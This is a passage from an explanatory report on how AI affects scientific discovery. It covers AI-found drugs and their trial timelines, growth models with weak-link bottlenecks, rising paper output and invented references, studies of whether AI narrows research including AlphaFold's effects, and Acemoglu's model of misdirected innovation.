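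AI shortened the search for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but its clinical trials still take years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, credits AI with finding both the biological target and the molecule. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, reports that getting from target to a candidate for preclinical testing took about 18 months, compared with the two and a half to four years that Insilico says traditional methods take. In a Phase IIa trial, patients on one dose level gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. This is encouraging, but Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, notes that the trial had only 71 patients. Phase III began recruiting in September 2026 and its main results are not due until the end of October 2029, so this trial alone will take about twice as long as the search for the molecule.

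AI-designed drugs seem more likely to pass the first stage of human trials. Heffernan cites an analysis of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials by March 2026, in which 77.8% succeeded in Phase I. ProMarket puts the historical norm at about half.

Phase II results are harder to interpret. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which AI-designed molecules succeeded about 40% of the time, and treats that as the industry's ordinary rate. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* also reports 40%, from the research firm PitchBook, but presents it as an improvement on an industry average of 29%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45%, also compared with 29%. PitchBook's 40% came from companies that had completed just ten trials in total. Even if all ten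 were Phase II trials, ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would do at least that well about a third of the time.

If Phase I success rose from 50% to 80% and the later stages stayed the same, approvals would rise from 12% of candidates to about 19%. The same number of candidates would yield many more medicines, but each one would still take as long to reach patients.

Whether any AI-designed drug has been approved yet depends on what counts as AI-designed. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), updated in October, reports that none has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But in September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a treatment for a bile duct cancer, which Relay Therapeutics discovered with a platform that combines computation and laboratory experiments. A decision on Takeda's zasocitinib, which people also often call AI-designed,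 is due in early 2027.

### Which steps could get shorter

Some of the delay comes from biology and some from how people organise the work. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company got most of its speed by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that AI was not the bottleneck, which seems right. The example also shows that spending money on removing a bottleneck can shrink it quickly.

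Regulators can also shorten the path to approval. By default, the FDA now expects one good trial before it approves a new drug, rather than more than one. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* says this could bring drugs to American patients sooner, but warns that other countries and insurers may still want more evidence. Under a separate voucher scheme, the FDA approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after the companies applied, according to BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED*. Both were supplementary applications, and by November there were reports that the scheme might be ending. Faster review also doesn't shorten the years spent following patients in a trial.

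It might be better to run fewer trials that fail. Several companies now simulate trials with virtual patients, which takes a month or less. KSL reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials in July 2026 and got five of the first six right. It correctly predicted a disappointing result for Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran, but wrongly predicted success for Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen. However, four of the six trials had poor or weak results, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right four times. If such forecasts prove reliable, they would help companies avoid the most expensive kind of failure without making any single trial faster.

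### Can AI remove the last weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks. Speeding up a task that holds back the whole economy is very profitable, so inventors should concentrate on such tasks. Capable is an example. Drug development as a whole is a less convincing one, because McKinsey found that investment in AI drug discovery, $8.4 billion in 2025, goes mainly to designing molecules, where the technology already works best, and much less to the long trials that are the bottleneck, though this may eventually change. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial.

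Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from the past 40 years will hold once AI can recombine earlier research or work as a digital employee. In the model, human labour improves slowly and ultimately limits growth. If firms can buy digital workers the way they buy machines, that limit loosens. This criticism is fair, though Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a working model.

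Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak, accepts most of Jones's framework but thinks automation will go much faster. In Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because general-purpose robots should match ordinary human workers by around the end of this decade. In this view, once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, it hardly matters how much it used to hold back output, and energy and other physical limits would constrain output instead.

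By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and machines have been taking over a little under 2% of the remainder each year. To bring the 19% down to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remainder every year. In the computer industry, which automated about as fast as any that Jones and Tonetti studied, the rate was around 4%. Bayesian Investor expects this acceleration because AI now learns skills that carry over from one task to another, which earlier machines could not do. The evidence for this is strong in software and mathematics, but it is much less certain that it extends to physical work, since even purpose-built laboratory robots still need people to clear up after them.

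The limits may also ease because people who can't get a scarce input often use something else. Robin, an AI system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, proposed testing treatments for an eye disease on fresh human cells and fragments of light-sensing cells. A commenter on Blekhman's essay notes that the laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were easier to get and quicker to work with. The substitutes presumably made the test less like a real eye. Jones and Tonetti allow for this kind of change over longer periods. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, later used oxen, and now use satellite-guided tractors. A σ estimated over a few years may therefore be too low for a forecast that runs to 2075.

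### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Physical work is a better test of the two sides' predictions than new theorems or higher benchmark scores, because both sides expect AI to excel at tasks a computer can check. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they think will need people for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs the economy needs in order to grow. If robots are rewiring houses at a competitive price by then, that will be strong evidence against the slow version of the model.

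Growth figures could rule out the fast version nearly as soon, because in that version growth exceeds 6% by 2030, compared with an American average of about 2% over the past 150 years. The slow version is harder to test. Jones and Tonetti compared a variant in which machines eventually do every task with one in which some tasks always need people, and growth looked the same in both for 75 years. The difference appears only much later, when nearly all income goes to the owners of machines in the first variant and to workers in the second.

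The share of income that goes to computers could give an earlier sign. It has fallen since 2000 as computing got cheaper, which is what we would expect if weak links limit output. If the share now rises for years while computing keeps getting cheaper, computers are either taking over new tasks quickly or replacing other inputs more easily than before.

In medicine, the most useful measures are Phase II success rates and the time from first human trial to approval. A high Phase I success rate shows that AI can design safe molecules, which few people still dispute. For research in general, Benjamin Jones suggests a more direct approach of breaking a project into tasks, deliberately varying the effort put into some of them, and measuring how much the whole project gains. A few such experiments, in fields with different amounts of laboratory work, would give estimates of σ that don't rely on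 data from factories in the 1970s.

### Slow benefits and fast harms

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links, though they sound reassuring to people who worry about AI moving too fast, may make its risks arrive sooner than its benefits. Breaking one link can ruin a chain that improving one link would barely strengthen.

For a task that accounts for 5% of the economy, with σ at 0.5, the formula implies that making the task ten times as productive raises total output by about 5%, while cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers total output by 31%. Software accounts for around 2% of the economy, so even infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. But someone who used an AI with superhuman programming skills to bring down the financial system could do far more than 2% worth of damage.

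Those losses would last only until people repaired the damage or found a substitute. Attackers also face weak links. Charles Jones gives hacking a virology laboratory as another example, but someone who wants to start an epidemic must still obtain, grow and spread a virus, and an AI's skill at coding does not remove those steps. His argument is strongest for cyberattacks such as one on a bank's software, which can happen almost entirely on computers and so avoid most of the slow physical steps that hold back medicine.

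## What AI does to the output and focus of science

AI could increase the number of papers without increasing how much scientists discover, and it could narrow the range of questions they study. Either could happen without the other. Scientists who use AI clearly publish more, but it is harder to show that progress has not kept up, and studies disagree about whether AI narrows research.

### The production-progress paradox

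The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to make it worse. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for a slowdown includes the work on research productivity and disruptive papers described earlier, as well as the age of discoveries that win Nobel prizes. About 90% of the discoveries that won a prize in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could mean slower recognition instead of slower progress. It could even fit with faster progress, because the number of prizes each year hardly changes.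 If scientists make more prizeworthy discoveries than there are prizes, discoveries have to wait longer to win. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case that progress has slowed relative to the money and people going into science, and they concede that the overall trend is less clear.

Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When too many appear, they rely on the famous ones and are less likely to notice unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, so a safe project that yields several papers is better for a career than a risky one that might yield a single breakthrough. If AI makes papers easier to write, both problems should get worse.

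This depends on overproduction being the cause of the slowdown. The main rival explanation is that the easy discoveries have already been made. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because new tools keep opening new fields, which have easy discoveries of their own. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that new fields open fast enough to make up for the old ones. If discoveries are getting harder to make, the growing number of papers may be mostly a symptom of the slowdown, and making papers easier to produce would do less damage.

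Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread errors, which could slow science regardless of what caused the original slowdown. They report that even before generative AI, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found no clinically useful tools. Reviewers rarely check the code behind a paper and often can't, because the authors don't share it. But AI can also look for errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could help if journals and funders rewarded people for finding them.

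### Paper volume, peer review and retractions

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who started drafting with language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. Castellacci and colleagues note that the gains were especially large for people whose first language isn't English, so some of the extra papers may report good work that was previously held up by the effort of writing in a foreign language.

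But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing, which used to be a sign of a better paper, is now a sign of a worse one when the paper was written with AI. This matters because checking results takes a lot of work, so editors and moderators use prose quality as a quick filter. Data & Society describes the effect on arXiv, the main website for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, which received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. Moderators used to skim abstracts but now have to read more carefully to spot polished papers with nothing in them. The website's rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension.

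Journals have seen a similar surge in submissions. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were up 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. A journal that had an unusually quiet 2025 is more likely to be in the smallest group and would probably have grown in 2026 anyway, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the weakest journals are filling up with AI-written papers. The larger percentage rise also amounts to fewer papers per journal, about 11 extra for one that used to get 14 a quarter, compared with 300 for one that used to get 1,500.

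Invented references are a more direct sign of careless AI use. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the rate of invented references rose about tenfold, from one for every 2,828 papers in 2023 to one for every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The great majority of papers still had none, and the figures are only weak evidence of how common mistakes in data or reasoning are, since those are harder to detect.

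Retractions should catch some of those. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined more than 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024 and found that journals had retracted research that used AI substantially more often than other research, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields. Some of the difference may be due to more scrutiny rather than worse research, because papers that use AI also get more citations, and more readers means more people who might notice a problem. The data end in 2024, so they don't show how the surge of 2025 and 2026 affected retractions.

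All this supports the first half of the paradox. Production is up, and the people who filter papers are struggling. Testing the second half requires measuring discoveries.

### A study that seemed to measure discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to do that. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to teams in random order, so differences between teams could be attributed to the tool. Scientists who had it reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and prototypes of new products rose by 17%.

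Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave few details, citing student privacy. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university.

The paper was attractive because, unlike other studies, it had a randomised rollout, counted materials instead of papers, and followed the discoveries through to products. It also reported a downside, since most of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less. But the company was anonymous and its data were confidential, so readers couldn't check any of this. Now that the paper has been withdrawn, the 44% figure is not evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it fails to, and arguments that relied on it need another source.

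The remaining evidence is more modest. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that papers linked to the protein predictor AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Patents were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to cite research that built on it. This suggests practical value beyond more publications, although the effect on patent citations was similar to that of other frontier methods in the field.

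### Illusions of understanding

Scientists could also misjudge their field's progress. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI can give scientists "illusions of understanding". As Castellacci and colleagues summarise the idea, working through a difficult subject normally exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge. If AI removes the difficulty, the gaps remain but the person no longer notices them.

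Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical example of how accurate predictions can hide a lack of understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the movements of the planets very accurately, because they added another small circle to a planet's path whenever the predictions were off. The Sun-centred model was about as accurate, and astronomers eventually preferred it because it was a far simpler explanation. An AI model that predicts well could similarly leave a mistaken theory in place, since nobody would have a pressing reason to replace it.

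Messeri and Crockett argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. The closest evidence Castellacci and colleagues cite comes from students learning to program. In two experiments, access to a language model didn't change how much students learned on average. Students who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. If working scientists are similar, whether they fall for the illusion depends on how they use AI.

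Under one illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe, scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help to test. Scientists in the field might not notice this narrowing, so researchers have looked for it in published papers.

### Measuring the breadth of research

The best-known study of how AI affects the output and focus of science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. They left out computer science and mathematics because researchers there often develop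 AI methods instead of applying them.

As well as publishing 3.02 times as many papers a year, scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Part of the citation gap comes from the extra papers, since they received about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

The gap in output may arise partly because scientists who publish more are more likely to be counted as AI users. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count a scientist as an AI user if they have published at least one paper that used AI. If each paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of qualifying, compared with 10% for someone with ten papers, even if AI made neither more productive. They found that the advantage held among scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, so the definition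 probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Differences in ambition or funding that appeared later could still contribute.

To measure breadth, they used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Papers on similar subjects end up close together. They then:

1. drew 1,000 AI papers from a field at random and found their average position;
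2. measured the distance from that point to the farthest of the 1,000 papers;
3. did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI;
4. repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and compared the typical distances.

The distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and it was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread across their part of the map, so the result doesn't depend only on the farthest paper in each sample.

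### How large is 4.63%?

The 4.63% fall is in a distance, though people often describe it as a fall in the number of topics, and Hao and colleagues write of the "collective volume" of topics. The corresponding loss of volume depends on how many independent directions research varies in. If there were only two, as in a flat circle, a radius 4.63% shorter would make the area 9% smaller. With ten, the volume would be 38% smaller. With all 768, almost nothing would be left, but real papers don't vary independently in all of them. So 4.63% can't be converted into a number of lost topics, and it could mean a small or a fairly large contraction.

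It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before and after AI. Only seven or eight of every 1,000 papers in the collection used AI, so even if those covered much less ground, science as a whole would hardly look different. AI papers would narrow science only if they replaced work on other subjects or came to make up much more of the total. This could happen, since the share of papers using AI has grown by a factor of about 11 in geology and 52 in biology since 1980, but it had not happened on any large scale in these data.

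The comparison also has a problem because papers that share any method probably have something in common. A thousand studies that use electron microscopes presumably cover less ground than a thousand studies chosen at random, but this wouldn't show that the microscope had narrowed science. AI papers also share a vocabulary of networks, training and accuracy, which may place them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ. Comparing AI papers with papers that use another widespread new method would be more informative than comparing them with all other papers.

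Hao and colleagues report that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%, but they measured engagement by citations, not by conversations or collaborations. They took all the papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted how many of them cite each other. Ten papers that cite the same earlier paper could have 45 citation links among them. If nine of those links exist when the earlier paper didn't use AI, a 22% fall would leave about seven when it did.

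Hao and colleagues think this happens because researchers crowd around popular problems, take little notice of each other, and so repeat each other's work. They may be right, but another of their results suggests a more benign explanation. Papers that cite an AI paper are spread 3.46% more widely than papers that cite an ordinary one. A geologist and a cardiologist may both cite a useful technique but have no reason to cite each other.

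### Does AI narrow research, or do data-rich fields adopt it first?

AI needs data, so scientists will use it most where data are plentiful. That alone would make AI papers cluster, even if no scientist changed topic because of AI. Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no bearing on it. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

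To separate the two explanations, one would check whether research narrows after AI arrives, and whether it narrows most where people use AI most. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) comes closest to this test. It analyzes 47,959 articles from six fields and finds that the topics within a typical paper became more closely related between 2010 and 2022, before most scientists had generative AI. The trend did not systematically break after 2022, and recent changes across 83 subfields had no clear link to how much each subfield had used AI. This counts against blaming generative AI for the narrowing. But the study measured the breadth of single papers, which can differ from the breadth of a field, since narrow papers could cover very different subjects and broad papers could all resemble each other.

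Other large studies appear to disagree. Castro-Torres and colleagues found, like Hao and colleagues, that research using AI is concentrated in fewer topics. Both teams used the same database, OpenAlex, so the agreement is partly a check on the method rather than wholly independent evidence. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science*, studied over a million papers and found AI papers more creative. The AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations.

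That score includes citations, so it will favour AI papers if people cite them because they are fashionable. Still, the two results are compatible, because an AI paper can join ideas that nobody had joined before while most other AI papers do something similar. Ding and colleagues found this kind of novelty in papers that applied existing AI tools. These papers tended to make unusual combinations of known ideas but introduced fewer new terms than papers that adapted AI to a particular scientific problem.

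Funding applications show a similar pattern. Ding and colleagues cite a study of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in which proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If that holds up, the pull towards familiar work may begin before any experiments are done.

### What happened to protein research after AlphaFold

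AlphaFold 2 offers a better test because so much changed at once. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released free predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Researchers can compare later work on proteins for which the release added a lot of information with work on those for which it added little.

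*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses a curated collection of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of whose shapes had been determined by experiment. AlphaFold added little for those 8%, but it gave biologists a shape to work with for the first time for the rest. Papers on the functions and diseases of these neglected proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the others, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's summary of the study, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes a team that had identified a key protein in zebrafish reproduction but lacked the expertise to find its shape. AlphaFold's prediction let the team go on to study how the protein worked.

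This is evidence against the idea that AI always draws scientists towards what they already know. But Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early experiments that test potential drugs on the neglected proteins. They suggest that biologists first have to work out which of these proteins matter in disease.

The effect on scientists who determine protein shapes experimentally is less clear. Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental shapes barely changed, so AlphaFold had not put these laboratories out of work. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined which proteins the laboratories chose. Before AlphaFold, the share of projects devoted to novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers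 that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose shapes it predicted reliably.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same public archive. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For a fully predicted protein, experimental results rose by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins that already had a known shape rose by 64%. Laboratories did not determine more shapes of proteins whose shape was previously unknown, and the ones they did determine were closer to proteins they already understood. They found fewer entirely new types of shape and more detail about how known proteins move and bind to other molecules.

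Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team compared. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel unless somebody had determined the shape of one with about 70% of the same sequence more than a year earlier. Mohnen and Gans measure how far a protein is from its nearest known relative. A protein can pass the first test and still have fairly close relatives, so laboratories may be studying more proteins that count as novel without moving much further from known ones. Sun and colleagues also compare the field with its own declining trend, so they could find a positive effect if the decline merely stopped. The 41% figure compares proteins with each other, so it can reflect a shift of effort towards well-predicted ones while the total stays about level, as Hill and Stein found.

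Together, the studies suggest that AlphaFold broadened the work of biologists who use protein shapes, while laboratories that determine the shapes mostly learned more about familiar kinds of protein. This second effect could cause problems later, because future systems will learn from the shapes that laboratories determine by experiment today, as AlphaFold learned from earlier ones. If laboratories stop studying unfamiliar kinds of protein, those systems may predict their shapes less accurately. Mohnen and Gans think too few laboratories will study them, because most of the benefit goes to others.

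### When AI favours safe or bold research

Sun and colleagues explain the difference between AlphaFold and other tools by where each tool most improves a scientist's chance of success, measured as the chance with AI divided by the chance without it. Scientists will move towards the problems where this ratio is highest, whether those are familiar or remote.

Suppose a familiar project has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 1 if it succeeded, while a remote one has a 5% chance and would be worth 5. Their expected values are 0.6 and 0.25, so a scientist picks the familiar one. If AI raises the chances to 66% and 15%, the expected values become 0.66 and 0.75, and the scientist switches. If it raises them to 90% and 6% instead, the familiar project becomes even more attractive. Knowing that a tool uses AI is therefore not enough to predict whether it will push research toward familiar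 or remote projects.

The economist Joshua Gans, who also worked on the protein study with Mohnen, has a model in which the direction depends on how powerful the AI is. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, imagines all possible questions along a line. Scientists have answered some of them, and the questions in between are more uncertain the farther they are from a known answer. For a question at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the uncertainty is

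*d*(*X* − *d*) ÷ *X*

which is greatest in the middle. AI can fill in gaps up to a certain length but can't go beyond the known answers. If doctors know what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can work out the effect of 30 mg, but not of 100 mg.

In the model, moderately capable AI makes research more cautious, while powerful AI makes it bolder. Scientists want their discoveries to be useful, and a discovery is most useful if AI can fill in everything between it and what people already know. Suppose that without AI they would choose a question four steps beyond what is known. If AI can bridge only one step, adjusting to it isn't worthwhile, so they still go four steps. If it can bridge three, they may settle for a question three steps away, because AI can then fill in the whole gap. If it can bridge six, they go six steps.

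Gans doesn't regard the cautious stage as a loss, because the shorter step is worth more to the people who use the results. His conclusions also depend on what AI does. In another version of the model in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, AI that helps scientists directly makes work in established areas easier and encourages them to stay there. In *Growth in AI Knowledge*, a companion model, far-reaching AI encourages so much exploration that it leaves gaps between discoveries, which can slow economic growth.

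Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find almost the reverse pattern for companies. In their model, firms invent things by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas is riskier but produces more radical and profitable inventions. AI helps with all combinations, but most with distant ones, so a little automation leads firms to attempt more radical inventions. But AI also helps their competitors. As it takes over more research tasks, rival inventions arrive faster, and each firm has less time to profit from its own before being overtaken. Past a certain level of automation, and under specific conditions, firms go back to safer, more incremental inventions.

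The two models differ mainly in what limits the reward for a bold discovery: whether AI can connect it to existing knowledge (Gans) or how soon a competitor replaces it (Bazzichi and colleagues). Gans's model therefore seems closer to university science and the other to commercial research, so stronger AI could make university scientists bolder and companies more cautious at the same time. Bazzichi and colleagues show that knowledge can still grow faster with smaller steps if the steps come often enough, although in some cases firms choose steps that are too small for society's good. Both models are theoretical, and neither has been fitted to data on how scientists choose their projects.

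### Evidence from before research agents

Very little of this evidence concerns AI agents that plan and carry out research. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes but doesn't choose research questions. The data used by Hao and colleagues end in March 2025, and the AI methods they found most often include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques much older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues describe their results for generative AI as preliminary. The data used by Castro-Torres and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues stop at 2024. One of the measures Ding and colleagues use is a ten-year citation count, which can be complete only for papers from about 2015 or earlier.

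The 2026 figures on submissions and invented references measure only production. They are recent enough to include some papers written by AI agents, but they don't separate those from papers whose authors used a chatbot to improve their English.

Agents might not follow the older pattern. Most of the tools in these studies analyse existing data, which limits them to areas where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI would open up more of science if it could also gather new kinds of data. A robot laboratory such as the A-Lab can do that, though only for materials its ovens and scanners can handle. But the person or machine choosing its experiments will still rely on what earlier scientists thought worth studying.

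## Why the direction of research can be wrong before AI enters

Earlier scientists' views of what was worth studying depended a good deal on who paid them. Companies now do most research. The OECD (2026) reports that they carried out 73% of research and development, measured by spending, in its member countries in 2024, up from 67% in 2010. Governments pay for some of this work. In the European Union, companies did 66.5% of research by spending in 2024, universities 21.4%, government bodies 10.8% and non-profit organisations 1.3%, according to figures posted by BCCCI.

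Government budgets for research are shrinking and moving towards defence. They fell by more than 5% after inflation among the nine countries that had submitted official figures for 2025 by March 2026, and by 7.9% in the United States. The OECD also reports that budgets for defence research grew by 11.5% in the European Union and 17.9% in Japan, while budgets for energy and environmental research fell by 8%.

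Each group wants something different from research. A company wants an invention it can sell before rivals copy it. A government may want better weapons, a healthier population or a domestic chip industry. University scientists mostly want the respect of other scientists, which brings jobs and grants.

Inventors respond to such rewards. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews the evidence. After American health policy enlarged the market for certain vaccines, clinical trials of them became about 2.5 times as likely. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of American cotton, British inventors patented many more spinning machines suited to Indian cotton, but no more weaving machines than usual.

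Following money doesn't by itself send research in the wrong direction. Inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent, so companies do too little research overall. But if every company captured the same fraction of the value, the most profitable projects would still be the most useful ones. The direction goes wrong when that fraction differs from project to project. (The standard for distortion here is social value.)

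### When profit is a poor guide

Some inventions harm people who neither make nor buy them. Suppose a carmaker could earn €10 million by improving either its petrol engine or its electric motor, and the petrol engine would cause €4 million more climate damage. The company has no financial reason to choose the electric motor unless somebody makes it pay for the damage.

Profit margins also differ between equally useful products. A vaccine that several firms can make may sell for little more than it costs to make, while a drug for dying patients can sell for far more because insurers pay. Acemoglu's example is Yervoy, a melanoma drug that extended life by about four months and went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses. At the other extreme, no company would run an expensive trial to test whether a certain exercise routine prevents heart disease, because it couldn't charge people for exercising.

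Rewards can also come too late. Drug companies usually apply for a patent when they discover a drug, since a rival might otherwise beat them to it, and an American patent lasts 20 years from then. A drug that takes three years to test leaves 17 years of protected sales, and one that takes 18 years leaves two. Patients also lose by waiting, so society too should prefer quick projects, other things equal. The problem is that the company's incentive shrinks faster than the drug's value to society. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) measures this by comparing the protected years with the drug's whole useful life. If each year's benefit counts for 5% less than the year before, then

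protected share of the drug's value = 1 − 0.95^(20 − years of testing)

This comes to about 58% for the quick drug and under 10% for the slow one. Companies more impatient than society would favor the quick drug even more.

Races cause a different problem, because a researcher who joins one takes some of the prize from the others. Suppose a cure for one disease is worth 100 and a cure for another is worth 50. A team working alone on either disease has a 40% chance of curing it, and two teams working on the same disease have a 50% chance between them. If both teams work on the more valuable cure, the total expected value is 50, and each team can expect 25. If they work on different diseases, the total rises to 60, but the team working on the less valuable cure can expect only 20. So both teams work on the more valuable cure, and society is 10 worse off.

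### Choosing between two technologies

Acemoglu models two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric engines, but that can differ in their profit margins and in the harms that producers don't pay for. A fixed number of scientists choose between the two, and each works on the one where an invention would earn more.

Two forces then pull against each other. As a technology improves, its products get cheaper, so further inventions earn less and scientists move to the other technology. But past inventions also make new ones in the same field easier, which keeps scientists where they are. The strength of this second force is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to the workers who use the two technologies, and a high σ weakens the pull back towards the lagging technology. Research settles into a stable mix of the two only if

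δ × σ < 1

If the product is above 1, all the scientists end up working on one technology, and which one depends on where they started.

When the condition holds, Acemoglu can compare the market's mix with the best one. Let the ratio be the level of technology 2 divided by that of technology 1. Then

best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(m₁ ÷ m₂) × (1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁)]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

Here m is each technology's profit margin as a share of its price, and τ (tau) is the harm it does to others as a share of the value it adds. If the margins and harms are equal, the result is 1 and the market's mix is the best one. Otherwise the exponent magnifies the difference. The exponent is about 5.7 in one of the energy estimates, so a harm of only 13% makes the best ratio less than half the market's. The comparison assumes that a government can move scientists between technologies but can't change prices or tax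 the harm.

Acemoglu estimated δ and σ from past changes in what was worth inventing. For automation he used ageing workforces, which make robots more valuable. For health he used the burden of 279 diseases, and for energy the effect of fuel prices on car patents. The main estimates are:

| Technology 2 compared with technology 1 | Source of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Loss of welfare |
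|---|---|---|---|
| Automation compared with other industrial technology | Harm to workers of 7% | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% |
| Cures compared with prevention | Margins of 63% and 32% of the price | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel engines compared with clean ones | Climate harm of 13% | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |

He asks readers to treat these results with "ample caution" because the harms and margins are even less certain than δ and σ. With other reasonable statistical choices, the automation ratio is as low as 0.34 and the health ratio as low as 0.11.

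The automation estimate also appears to contain a mistake. The paper's *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* calculate the 7% harm as

0.15 × (1 ÷ 0.63) × 0.39 × 0.73 = 0.07

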